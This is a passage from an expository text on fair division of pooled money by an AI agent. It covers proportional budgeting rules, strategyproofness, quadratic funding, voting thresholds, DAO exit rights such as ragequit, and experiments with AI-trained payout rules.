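Without the weights, the rule would keep the 60:40 split and give A $8,400 and C $5,600. The last member would have paid $4,000 more to get $1,600 more for C. Weighting the sum rule by contribution creates the opposite problem. C's backers have paid in $8,000 and A's $6,000, so all $14,000 would go to C, and one member's extra payment would leave A's six backers with nothing.

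Brandl and colleagues' main result is that the contribution-weighted Nash rule always avoids the first problem. Every extra dollar a member pays in adds at least a dollar to the projects that member finds acceptable. The rule is also efficient, meaning that no other division would help one member without hurting another. The agent can always account for the result as if each member's money had gone only to projects that member accepts. Brandl and colleagues know of no other efficient rule that guarantees the effect of extra dollars for any number of projects. That guarantee seems to me the right kind to look for in a pool that depends on voluntary contributions.

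However, members can value a project they find acceptable much less than their favourite. Suppose two neighbours each have $1,000 and a pet project that the other considers worthless. Each values a dollar spent on their own pet project at 1.5 and a dollar spent on a shared project at 1. Each gets 1,500 if both fund their pet projects, but 2,000 if both fund the shared project. An efficient rule that gives both neighbours something therefore has to spend some of the money on the shared project, even though it is neither's first choice.

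The Nash rule can give members a reason to stay out of the pool. Suppose three donors have $1,000 each, and each values a dollar spent on a shared project at 1 and a dollar spent on their own pet project at 1.9. If all three join, the rule puts $3,000 into the shared project, and each donor gets a value of 3,000. If one stays out, the rule still puts the other two donors' $2,000 into the shared project. The absent donor gets 2,000 from that and 1,900 from funding the pet project, for a total of 3,900. Brandl and colleagues proved that with at least three members and four projects, no efficient rule can always prevent this. The problem is more serious for charitable donors, who can easily give elsewhere, than for residents whose individual shares wouldn't pay for a gardener.

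Under this rule, a project can also lose money because one more member approves it, so a sports club might do better with fewer supporters, as *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent* (2024) observes. In the smallest known example, with nine members and four projects, the extra approval cuts a project's share from 66.7% to 65.8%. Nobody seems to have found a large drop, but the agent would still have trouble explaining a small one to the club.

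### Efficiency, fairness and honesty

Members can also gain by hiding what they like. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin give the simplest example under the maximin rule. Three members pay in $1,000 each. The first approves trees or benches, the second only benches, and the third only lights. If all are honest, benches and lights get $1,500 each. If the first member claims to want only trees, each of the three projects gets $1,000, so $2,000 goes to projects the first member likes instead of $1,500. The same lie gains nothing under the Nash rule, which gives benches $2,000 when all are honest.

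The Nash rule fails in a slightly larger case, based on a construction in Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*. Four members pay in $1,000 each.

| Member | Approves | Satisfaction if all are honest | Satisfaction if the third hides "benches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Trees, paving | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Second | Trees, lights | 2,000 | 2,000 |
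| Third | Benches, lights, paving | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Fourth | Benches | 2,000 | 1,000 |

If all the members answer honestly, the rule spends $2,000 each on trees and benches. If the third member hides a liking for benches, the rule treats that member as poorly served and spends $1,000 on each of the four projects. This halves the funding for benches, the only project the fourth member wanted.

Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, proved that with at least six members and four projects, no rule is efficient, strategyproof and sure to spend something on at least one project that each member approves. The last condition is a very weak standard of fairness, since a single cent would meet it. The proof, which they found with a computer program that checks logical constraints, runs through 386 different sets of approvals.

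If the rule must also treat all members alike and all projects alike, five members are enough, and the proof is short. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) gave the proof in a later talk with the same title. The version below adds project names.

| Member | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | Trees |
| 2 | Trees, lights |
| 3 | Trees, paving |
| 4 | Benches, lights |
| 5 | Trees, benches |

Swapping benches and lights makes members 2 and 5 trade wishes and changes nothing else, so the rule must give benches and lights the same amount. That amount can't be zero, because member 4 would then get nothing. Some money therefore goes to lights, which member 5 doesn't want.

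Now member 5 claims to approve benches and paving. This time swapping "lights" and "paving" changes nothing, so those two must get the same amount. If that amount were more than zero, the agent could move a dollar from lights to trees and a dollar from paving to benches, which would benefit member 1 and, by the members' stated wishes, harm nobody. An efficient rule therefore spends nothing on lights or paving, and all the money goes to trees and benches, as member 5 wanted. Under the Nash rule, the lie raises member 5's satisfaction from about 4,350 to 5,000 in a $5,000 pool.

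An agent has to decide which of the three properties to give up. If it uses the sum rule, it gives up fairness. It could instead use the conditional utilitarian rule, which spends each member's money on the most popular of the projects that member approves. This rule is strategyproof and fair to each member, and in the ten-member pool it produces the same $6,000 and $4,000 split as the Nash rule. It is also efficient when there are at most three projects or at most four members, so agents for small pools may not have to give up any of the three properties.

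In larger pools the conditional utilitarian rule can waste money, though members might not mind. Given the five sets of approvals after the lie, it spends $3,000 on trees, $1,000 on benches and $500 each on lights and paving. Moving the money for lights and paving to trees and benches would help member 1 and leave the others no worse off. But the backers of trees paid in only $3,000, so an extra $500 for trees would have to come from someone who doesn't approve of them, and in a voluntary pool that member might reasonably refuse. A stronger objection is that the rule gives weaker protection than the Nash rule to groups whose members agree on only some projects.

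The Nash rule is not strategyproof, but Aziz, Lederer and Vollen found that a lie can at most double a member's satisfaction. Nor can a group coordinate its lies so that every member more than doubles theirs. These limits hold even when extra money for a project brings diminishing returns. They also proved that no rule can have a lower limit if, like the Nash rule, it guarantees every group with a project in common an average satisfaction proportional to the group's size. In almost all their simulations of the Nash rule, at least one member could gain by lying, but the gains were never substantial. Under the maximin rule and some others, the possible gain grows with the number of projects or members.

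A member usually has to know what the others have said to work out how to gain by misreporting their own wishes. An agent can make this harder by collecting everyone's wishes before revealing any of them. It should not assume that the calculation will be too much trouble for members, since they may have software to do it.

The conflict also depends on how members value the projects. All these examples assume that a member who approves two projects cares only about their combined funding. *Balanced Donor Coordination* (2023) studies donors who care instead about whichever of their charities has the least money. If the three flexible members in the ten-member pool felt this way, they would top up B and C to $2,000 each and leave A with $6,000. For donors like these, one rule is efficient and strategyproof and spends each person's money only on charities they support. An agent should therefore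 ask members whether one approved project can replace another, because the answer changes both the best division and members' reasons to lie.

### When projects have a fixed price

A playground is no use if the pool pays for only 60% of it. Suppose ten members again have $1,000 each, but now every project has a fixed cost. Six members back both P1 and P2, which cost $5,000 each. The other four back P3, which costs $4,000. An agent that funds projects in order of votes spends all the money on P1 and P2 and has nothing left for P3.

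The method of equal shares avoids this by giving each voter an equal part of the budget to spend. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced it in 2021, and cities in three European countries have since used it. It works as follows:

1. For each project, find the smallest amount ρ that would cover the cost if every backer paid ρ, or all they had left if that was less. In symbols, the sum of min(bᵢ, ρ) over the backers must equal the cost, where bᵢ is what backer i has left.
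2. Fund the project with the smallest ρ and deduct the payments.
3. Repeat until no remaining project has backers who can afford it.

At the start, ρ is $833 for P1 and P2 and $1,000 for P3. The agent breaks the tie in favour of P1, and its six backers pay $833 each. They have $1,000 left between them, or $167 each, which is too little to fund P2. The four backers of P3 then pay $1,000 each. The method funds P1 and P3 and leaves $1,000 unspent.

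Leftover money is easier to handle in a pool of members' own money than in a city budget, where the city has to find some other use for it. The $1,000 belongs to the six people who didn't spend it, so the agent can refund about $167 to each of them or carry it over to the next round.

But the leftover can be much larger. Add a project P4, which costs $1,000 and has four backers, two from each camp. The rule funds it first, at $250 per backer. It funds P1 next, with two backers paying their last $750 each and the other four paying $875 each. The backers of P3 now have only $3,500 between them, so they can't fund it, although the pool has exactly $4,000 left.

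A common remedy is to run the method again with slightly larger imaginary shares, as long as the real budget covers the chosen projects. With $1,125 each, the members buy P4, P1 and P3, which together cost exactly $10,000. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes other variants, including one that allows limited overspending on projects with broad support. Members should agree on a remedy before they vote, because in this example the choice determines whether P3 goes ahead.

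*Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) describes equal shares as the only known rule that runs quickly on large problems and satisfies "extended justified representation". Under this standard, if the members of a group all approve the same set of projects and their shares would cover its cost, at least one of them must get at least as many approved projects as the set contains. This guarantee is modest. In the example with P4, before the remedy, two of P3's backers get nothing, but the standard still holds because the other two get P4.

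An agent can't always choose an outcome in the core instead, because with fixed prices the core may be empty. Suppose that Ines, Tom and Noor each put in $1,000, and that a shed, a garden and a bench cost $2,000 each, so the pool can afford only one. If it builds the shed, Tom and Noor would rather leave with their $2,000 and build the garden. If it builds the garden, Ines and Noor would rather leave and build the bench. If it builds the bench, Ines and Tom would rather leave and build the shed. None of the three choices is in the core, because each gives two members a reason to leave.

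Some mandates may reserve certain projects for a majority vote and divide only the rest of the money proportionally. *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) compares ways to do this, and the choice can affect which projects are funded. Suppose the majority has already picked P1 in the original example. If the agent splits the remaining $5,000 equally, the minority helps pay for P1. Each member has $500, so the four who want P3 can raise only $2,000, which is too little to buy it. If the agent first charges the cost of P1 to the six who wanted it, the four keep $1,000 each and can buy P3.

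### Asking members for whole budgets

Each member could propose a complete budget instead of approving projects. The agent might then average the proposals, but members can shift an average toward what they want by exaggerating, as with the pool that copied the average share of stocks in its members' private accounts. A median is harder to manipulate, but it can leave a minority with nothing. If six members want everything to go to A and four want everything to go to C, the median share is 100% for A and zero for C.

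When there are two projects, the agent can fix this by adding eleven made-up votes to the ten real ones, at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and taking the median of all 21. Here the median is 60%, which is proportional. The rule is also strategyproof. A member who wants more than 60% already counts as a vote above the median, so asking for more changes nothing, and asking for less can only move the result further from what they want.

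With three or more projects, the separate medians may not add up to 100%. Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Wortman Vaughan solved this in 2021 by raising the made-up votes together until the medians do. Suppose three members each want all the money for a different project. Each project then has one real vote at 100% and two at 0%, and the agent adds four made-up votes at 0, t, 2t and 3t. The median of the seven votes is t, so the three medians add up to 100% when t is one third, and each project gets a third of the money.

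The method is strategyproof, and it divides the money proportionally when every member wants only one project. It isn't always efficient. With more than two projects, no rule can be efficient, fair and strategyproof under two common ways of measuring how far a budget is from a member's ideal. Members must also have a full budget in mind, which is hard for someone who cares about only one project.

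Knapsack voting is a similar idea for projects with fixed prices. Each voter picks a set of projects that fits within the budget. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* reports that 32 elections on a Stanford University platform used it as the main ballot. Voters often picked cheaper projects than they did when they could approve a fixed number of them. An agent may therefore get different wishes from the same people if it changes the form of its question.

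### Quadratic funding

The rules so far divide money that is already in the pool. Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in a 2019 paper, uses a central fund to add to what members choose to give. If members give c₁, c₂, … cₙ to a project, it receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A project with one donor who gives $16 gets $16. If four people give $4 each, it gets (4 × 2)² = $64, and if sixteen people give $1 each, it gets $256. The central fund pays the difference between the donations and the total, so projects gain much more from having more donors than from getting larger gifts.

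The square roots correct a well-known failure of voluntary giving. Someone who gives alone stops when another dollar for the project is no longer worth a dollar to them, even if it would also benefit many others. Under quadratic funding, a small extra gift from a person who has given c increases the project's funding by S/√c times the extra gift, where S is the sum of the square roots of all gifts. That person therefore stops giving when another dollar of project funding is worth √c/S dollars to them. These values sum to 1 across all donors, so the last dollar the project receives is worth one dollar to the group, which is the condition for the best level of funding.

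The argument assumes that donors act separately, that the central fund can cover whatever the formula requires, and that each named donor is a different person. If a project has only one real donor, a $100 gift under one name brings it $100, but the same gift split among 25 names at $4 each brings it (25 × 2)² = $2,500. In general, splitting the gift equally among k accounts multiplies the project's money by k. The contribution-weighted Nash rule doesn't have this weakness, since two accounts with the same wishes count for as much as one account holding their combined money. The method of equal shares is also vulnerable to splitting if every account gets an equal share regardless of what it paid in.

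Identity checks can stop fake accounts but not collusion between real people. Ten members could each give $10 to a sham project, collect $1,000 and take home $100 each. In a pool, the extra $900 would be other members' money. Buterin has suggested reducing the subsidy for pairs of donors who often support the same projects. This makes collusion less profitable but also penalises neighbours who simply agree with each other.

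## Consent and exit: what a member can block and what a member can take out

A proportional rule will still leave some members unhappy, and someone must first agree to use it. Members who dislike a decision can try to block it, or they can take their share of the money and leave. The agent's freedom depends on how easy the mandate makes blocking and leaving.

### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

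In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. Raising the required number reduces the loss each member expects from decisions that go against them, which reaches zero under unanimity. It also increases the time and effort each member spends reaching agreement, steeply so near unanimity. The best threshold minimizes the combined burden of the expected loss and the time and effort.

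Suppose that in the ten-member pool, a rule requiring k members to agree costs each member k² dollars a year in meetings and bargaining. Suppose also that each member's expected losses rise by s dollars for every member whose consent the rule doesn't require, for a total of s × (10 − k). For values of s up to $20, the combined cost is lowest when k is half of s.

| Decision | s | Best threshold | Cost at that threshold | Cost under unanimity |
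|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine repairs | $4 | 2 of 10 | $36 | $100 |
| Choosing projects | $12 | 6 of 10 | $84 | $100 |
| Selling the main asset | $18 | 9 of 10 | $99 | $100 |

A pool should therefore have several thresholds, with the strictest for decisions that could cost a member the most. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about a simple majority, which is just one possible threshold. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that the best threshold isn't always in the middle, or even unique. In this example, if s is $19, requiring nine votes costs the same as requiring ten.

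An AI agent that interviews members and drafts compromises could reduce the time and effort needed to reach agreement. If it cut them to a quarter, the best approval threshold for routine repairs would rise from two members to eight. But it might not help much near unanimity, where much of the effort goes into dealing with hold-outs. When the group needs everyone's consent, each member can demand a large reward for agreeing, and the most stubborn do best. Members whose own software haggles for them could hold out longer.

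Buchanan and Tullock's argument also assumes that members choose the threshold before they know which side they will be on. They concede that the argument has little relevance where one lasting coalition already dominates. The six members who want only project A can win every majority vote, and once they know this, they have no selfish reason to accept a higher threshold. A pool should therefore set its thresholds before it asks members which projects they want.

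### What each threshold protects

| Rule for the ten-member pool | Who can stop a proposal |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one member |
| Supermajority of eight | Any three members |
| Simple majority with a quorum of five | As many opponents as supporters, or enough absentees |
| Approval unless someone objects | Any one member who notices in time |

The protection also depends on what happens when a vote fails. Suppose everyone then gets their $1,000 back and gives separately. In the earlier example, this gave each of the six a satisfaction of 6,000, each of the three flexible members 4,000 and the last member 2,500.

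Under a simple majority, the six can give everything to A. If they need seven votes, they can win over the last member by offering C slightly more than $2,500, which leaves the three with about 2,500 instead of 4,000. If they need eight, they must also win over one of the three, who won't accept less than $4,000 for B and C together. The six won't accept less than $6,000 for A. Any proposal that passes must therefore split the money 60:40 between the two camps, as the Nash product rule does.

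This works only because the members can get their money back. If a failed vote left the money idle for good, the six could make a final offer of a few dollars for C, and the others would be better off accepting it than getting nothing.

A quorum stops a handful of members from deciding for everyone, but it can reward opponents for not voting. If four members support a proposal, three oppose it and three don't care enough to vote, the proposal passes by four to three when the opponents vote, but fails when they stay away because four voters are too few for a quorum. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) compares ten DAOs and finds very different quorum requirements, such as 400,000 COMP tokens at CompoundDAO and 100 million BIT tokens at BitDAO. Fixed quorums like these get harder to reach as members lose interest.

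Approving proposals unless someone objects suits small, frequent decisions. The agent announces a payment and makes it after a few days if nobody objects. But this counts silence as consent, and members will leave many notices unanswered if the agent sends fifty a day. A single objector can also hold up every decision. As a compromise, objections could raise the share of votes needed to approve a proposal instead of blocking it. Some American zoning laws work this way. If the owners of a fifth of the nearby land protest against a change, the council needs more than a simple majority to approve it.

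### Delays and spending limits

Many DAOs put a delay between a vote and its execution. Members can use the time to look for mistakes, object or leave. In Baal, a later contract modelled on the Moloch DAO software described below, the member who sponsored a proposal can also cancel it during the delay.

Delays are a problem for an agent that must post collateral the same day. Members can instead vote in advance on how much collateral the agent may post, and apply the delay only to changes in that limit. A change that gives the agent more freedom should wait, but one that restricts it can usually take effect at once.

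Spending limits let the agent act alone on small matters. According to *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, a single decision-maker is the most efficient arrangement if only the time and effort of bargaining count. A limit avoids much of that bargaining while capping what members can lose to decisions they oppose.

The limit on what an agent may spend without asking has to cover total spending. If the agent may spend $500 at a time, it could do so every hour and spend $12,000 in a day, more than the whole pool. The limit should also count promises. A guarantee costs nothing to sign but may commit the pool to thousands of dollars later, and a $500 deposit on a $5,000 playground makes it hard for members to refuse the other $4,500.

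### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gave the two responses to a disappointing organisation their usual names, exit and voice. Exit means leaving, while voice means staying and pressing for change, for example by complaining, organising or voting. Loyalty leads some people to choose voice even when they could leave.

Hirschman worried that easy exit could weaken voice. Parents who are unhappy with a public school may move their children to a private one, and the public school then loses the parents most likely to demand improvements. Its staff may even welcome the drop in complaints. A pool has the same problem if its most attentive members leave first. An agent also learns less from a withdrawal than from a complaint, because a member can leave without explaining why.

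The option to exit can also strengthen members' voice, since an agent has more reason to respond to members who might withdraw their money. But people who can't leave sometimes organise because they have no other option. If a government raises the price of water fivefold, people still have to drink it, so protest may be their only response.

### How a member ragequits

*The Constitutions of Web3* (2024) lists exit among the rights that DAOs write into their constitutions, and it typically includes taking assets out. Moloch DAO, which pools money to fund shared software for the Ethereum blockchain, built this right into its code. Members hold shares that they can't sell, and they can exchange them for part of the treasury by ragequitting. In the first version, a decision goes through these steps:

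1. **Proposal.** A member puts down a deposit of 10 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and proposes new shares for an applicant, who offers money or work in return. Grants also take the form of new shares.
2. **Vote.** Members vote for seven days. The proposal needs more yes votes than no votes, counted by shares, and there is no quorum.
3. **Grace period.** Nothing happens for another seven days. Members who voted no or didn't vote can leave. The code makes those who voted yes stay until it has processed the proposal.
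4. **Withdrawal.** A leaver destroys some or all of their shares and receives a payout.
5. **Execution.** Anyone can trigger the final step for a reward of 0.1 ETH. If the proposal has passed, the software issues the new shares.

The payout is

treasury balance × shares destroyed ÷ total shares before the withdrawal

If each of the ten members has one share in a $10,000 treasury, the first to leave gets $10,000 × 1/10 = $1,000. The second gets $9,000 × 1/9, which is also $1,000, so nobody gains by leaving first.

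The grace period protects minorities against theft. If a majority voted itself a huge number of new shares, the other members could leave with their money before the shares existed. The grace period also makes divisive proposals more expensive for their supporters. In Moloch DAO's example, a guild with 100 shares grants one new share, which dilutes everyone by about 1%. If the half who voted no leave first, those who stay are diluted by about 2%. To limit this dilution, the proposal fails if the number of shares has fallen to less than a third of its level during the vote.

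Ragequit lets a member leave with their share of the treasury. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects, describes it as eliminating majority attacks. That is fair for a treasury held in cash whose members check it every week, but a member who misses the seven-day window to leave is not protected.

The payout formula also makes the price of new shares important. RaidGuild's *Token Entanglement* notes that its new members in effect pay for past projects. If the ten-member pool has spent $4,000 and has $6,000 left, an eleventh member who pays $1,000 for a share could take out only 7,000/11 = $636. If the price is too low, existing members lose money instead. For example, if the pool still has $10,000 and sells a share for $700, the buyer can leave at once with 10,700/11 = $973. According to *Repeated Auctions with Speculators* (2025), which models a DAO that auctions its memberships,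 such trades cap the size of the treasury if members can leave one by one at any time. An agent can avoid both problems by charging what a member could currently take out per share.

### A free exit right and the core

A free exit right limits the agent in practice to the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by leaving with its own share. In the ten-member pool, the only such outcome is $6,000 for A and $4,000 for C. To keep the pool together, an agent has to choose this division even if it gives no weight to fairness.

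Members can enforce this only if the agent announces its plan before spending, because they can't take out money that has already been spent. Members who want to leave together also have to find one another. The last member can take out $1,000 alone, but can put $4,000 into C only if the three flexible members join. If the agent keeps members' wishes secret to discourage misreporting, it is harder for dissatisfied members to form a group.

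Free exit can stop a pool from doing anything when the core is empty, meaning that under any plan, some group of members would do better by leaving together. This was the case when Ines, Tom and Noor could afford only one of three projects. They would get nothing built unless they promised to stay until the work was finished.

### When members race to leave

The Moloch formula is simple because it divides a balance that everyone can see. Many pools also own things that are hard to value. Suppose the ten-member pool has $10,000 on its books, with $6,000 in cash and a project booked at $4,000 but worth only $2,000. The pool is really worth $8,000, or $800 per member. If six members leave at book value, they take $1,000 each and use up the cash. The other four are left with a project worth $500 to each of them.

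At every step, a member gets more by leaving than by staying. After five members have left, the pool has $1,000 in cash and the project, so a sixth member can take $1,000 or keep a share worth $600.

An accurate valuation would remove this reason to leave, but members can have another. Suppose the project is worth $4,000 to patient owners but would fetch only $2,000 in a quick sale. Six members can leave with $1,000 each without harming the others. If a seventh left, the project would have to be sold quickly, and the last three would get $333 each. A member who expects a rush to leave should therefore join it, even if they would rather stay.

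Pools have several ways to discourage a race to leave. In the table, the project is worth $2,000, as in the first case, and six members again leave.

| How the pool pays leavers | Each of the six | Each of the four who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | $1,000 | $500 |
| Payment in kind | $800 | $800 |
| Redemption gate of $2,000 | $833 | $750 |
| Exit fee of 20% | $800 | $800 |
| A share of the cash only | $600 | $1,100 |

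With payment in kind, each member who leaves takes a tenth of everything, here $600 in cash and a $200 stake in the project. This is fair whatever the project is worth, so the agent doesn't have to value it. Moloch DAO's *STEAL THIS CODE* describes a second version of the software that can hold many kinds of token and gives a departing member a proportional part of each. A half-built playground is harder to divide than tokens are. A stake that only other members may buy can also be worth much less to a departing member than its share of the project's value.

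A redemption gate limits how much members can withdraw at one time. In the table, the six get $333 each at first, and the agent corrects the valuation before they withdraw the rest. The delay hurts members who need their money now. A gate can also make members rush to withdraw before it closes. In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission allowed some money market funds to suspend withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020 investors withdrew money faster from funds close to that threshold, and the Commission abolished these gates in 2023.

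An exit fee leaves part of each payout in the pool. The 20% fee is exactly right here because the books value the pool at $10,000, which is $2,000 too high. If the project were really worth $4,000, the same fee would cost each leaver $200 and give each of the four remaining members $300. The fee would also make the threat to leave less useful against a bad agent.

The last row shows the Moloch formula applied to this pool. The formula prevents a race, but members who leave give up their claim to the project, which amounts to a 25% exit fee.

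Members can also wind up the pool, so that everyone leaves at the same time. *Economic DAO Governance* (2024) proposes auctions for control of DAOs whose tokens trade for less than their share of the treasury. The winning bidder could close the DAO and pay every holder in proportion. This treats early and late leavers alike, but it would end projects that the market had wrongly judged worthless.

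### Where leaving cannot replace agreement

When a collective holds only cash and there are many similar pools nearby, members generally don't need to agree on much as long as anyone can leave. Agreement matters more when the collective holds land, water or shared infrastructure, because a villager who leaves can't take a share of an irrigation canal with them.

Leaving an agreement without leaving the place it covers can be worse. *The Rule of Unanimity*, also from *The Calculus of Consent*, considers drillers who impose costs on one another. A driller with better equipment than most may want a common limit on drilling, but stands to lose if a simple majority sets the quotas. Letting that driller quit the agreement and keep pumping would undermine the limit for everyone else. The group therefore needs to protect the driller from unfair quotas through its voting rule rather than through a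 right to exit.

Some members also can't afford to leave. Suppose that leaving costs $300 in fees, taxes and time. A member with $1,000 in the pool would put up with losing up to 30% of it before leaving, while a member with $10,000 would put up with losing only 3%. An agent that responds to the threat of exit will therefore give more weight to members with more money in the pool, even though all members have the same formal right to leave.

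A member with a large share can use the threat of leaving as a veto. In the earlier example where the last member paid in $5,000, the pool held $14,000. If the members want a $10,000 playground, that member's departure would leave them $1,000 short, so the member can demand something in return for staying, like a hold-out under unanimity. As a national example, the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder wrote in 2017 that even Social Democratic governments in Sweden kept taxes on invested capital low because the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40% of the country's stock market, could move its money abroad.

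A pool can weaken this veto by making members commit their money until a project is finished, or by requiring notice before large withdrawals. Both measures also reduce the protection exit gives everyone else. Members whose money is locked in need a stronger say over what the agent does with it.

### Investors who sell and investors who vote

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compared the two strategies for shareholders who object to pollution. In their model, a company does harm h to the rest of the world unless it spends d on cleaning up, so it should clean up whenever h is greater than d. Each investor gives some weight λ to other people's welfare, where 0 is purely selfish and 1 means that others count as much as oneself. An investor who owns a fraction x of the company votes for the cleanup if

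λ × (h − (1 − x)d) > x × d

The left side is the net benefit to others multiplied by the investor's concern for them, and the right side is the investor's own share of the cost. As x approaches zero, that cost does too, so anyone with even a little concern for others votes for the cleanup whenever it is worthwhile.

In 1984, the chemical company DuPont could have spent $19 million on incinerating a toxic chemical and avoided about $350 million of harm, but it chose to pollute. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million, and a vote on purely financial grounds would have gone against it. But an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market would have lost about 19 cents.

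Selling shares works less well than voting because less concerned investors buy them. If a fifth of investors refuse to own polluting companies, those companies' market value falls by only about a fifth of the cleanup cost. With DuPont's figures, nobody in the model sells unless some investors would give up 19 cents for a social gain of about $4.70 (a λ above about 0.04). Voting would need only a majority willing to give up 19 cents for a gain of $331 million. Selling can also do harm by pushing companies into cleanups that cost more than the damage they prevent.

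Broccardo and colleagues find that voting produces the best outcome if most investors care at least slightly about others, whereas selling does so only if everybody cares a good deal. If most investors are selfish, selling may achieve something but voting won't. They assume that everyone knows h and d, that the vote is binding, and that investors weigh the cost of the cleanup as well as the harm. Investors who ignored the cost would vote for too much cleanup. They also treat people's values as fixed, although they accept that public campaigns to sell shares may change minds better than a shareholder vote does.

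The evidence they review is consistent with selling having only a weak effect. For example, the campaign to divest from apartheid South Africa had no measurable effect on the share prices of South African companies. Voting has become more effective. The share of environmental and social proposals that won majorities rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021.

The case against exit is weaker for a pool that pays members who leave. A shareholder who sells to someone else takes no money out of the company, but a member who ragequits shrinks the treasury. Broccardo and colleagues similarly note that moving money between mutual funds changes how much each fund manages. The case for voting also depends on the size of the pool. A member of a ten-person pool owns a tenth of it, so the personal cost of a decision matters far more to that member than to the investor with 19 cents at stake.

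## Experiments with people: lab games, food donations and city budgets

In Broccardo and colleagues' model, voting works well if most investors will accept a small personal loss to spare others a large one. To test whether people behave this way, several research teams have given them real money to share. Other teams have worked with a food charity and with cities that wanted to divide their resources more fairly.

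### A payout rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a payout rule that people would vote for. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One of them, the head player, always gets 10, and the other three each get the same amount, from 2 to 10 depending on the group. Each player privately puts some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

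The researchers started with three rules from political philosophy. Under the strict egalitarian rule, every player receives the same amount. Under the libertarian rule, each player receives 1.6 times what they put in. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, players receive coins according to the fraction of their own coins that they gave. If the head player gives 5 of their 10 coins and the three other players each give both of their 2, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

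| Rule | Head player, who gave 5 | Each of the others, who gave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin given, and contributions fell as the game went on. Under the libertarian rule, head players gave more over time, but the rule does nothing to reduce inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players soon gave more, but head players, who often lose coins by giving, did not.

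To find a better rule, the team trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants had played. These simulated players voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to their starting coins, because this measure had best predicted real players' votes. The team then trained another network, by trial and error, to divide the fund to win the simulated players' votes. The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who give less than about half their coins.

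New groups of people played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again.

| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the trained rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They responded less to what players gave, and in particular paid poorer players too little for giving generously.

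The trained rule's narrowest win was over the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, the trained rule got 47.4% of the votes, which was statistically no different from a tie.

Players probably voted honestly. The chance that a group would replay a rule equalled that rule's share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. This is the same kind of lottery that Gibbard found to be strategyproof. However, players learned the rules only by playing, and they might have voted differently if they had known whether a person or an AI system had set their payouts.

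### What a majority can take from a minority

An agent trained to win votes may learn to serve the majority in ways that harm everyone else. Koster and colleagues accept this objection but consider it less pressing in their game, where the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one. They suggest adding protections for minorities, like those in law, to the training goal. They did not test a group with one poor player and three rich ones.

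Being able to stop contributing protected the head player. In unequal groups, the rule trained on simulated selfish players paid mainly the three poorer players, who had enough votes to win. But real head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and the rule lost.

Head players were safe because they could stop paying in, which works much like an exit right. Members who have already paid in don't have that protection. In the ten-member pool, an agent trained to win majority votes would learn to give all $10,000 to project A.

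### A pool that can run out

The common fund in that game reset every round, whereas a fishery or an endowment can run out. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units and cannot recover once it is empty. In each round, a manager divides money from the pool among four players, who keep some and return the rest. The returned money grows by 40%.

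If the manager hands out all 200 units and the players return 71% of them, the pool refills completely and the players keep 57 units between them. They can repeat this every round. If they return nothing, they keep 200 units once and the game ends.

The team compared an AI manager with three simple rules, using 40 groups for each. The equal rule gave every player the same amount, the proportional rule gave each player an amount in proportion to what they had just returned, and the mixed rule averaged the two.

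| Manager | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI | 65% | about 36% |

The equal rule rewards players who keep everything and let others refill the pool. Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, so has nothing to return and is permanently excluded, and often only one player was left.

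The AI manager also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It shared money more equally when the pool was full and was stricter when the pool was low. Players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and their shares were more equal. The AI manager was only slightly better than the mixed rule at keeping all four players in the game.

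The researchers trained the AI manager to maximise the total that players kept, which is the sum rule's goal. That goal left four people with nothing in the ten-member pool, but in this game it favoured keeping people in, because a player with no money can't help refill the pool.

The team then wrote a formula that imitates the AI manager. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, where

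w = (units in the pool ÷ 200)²²

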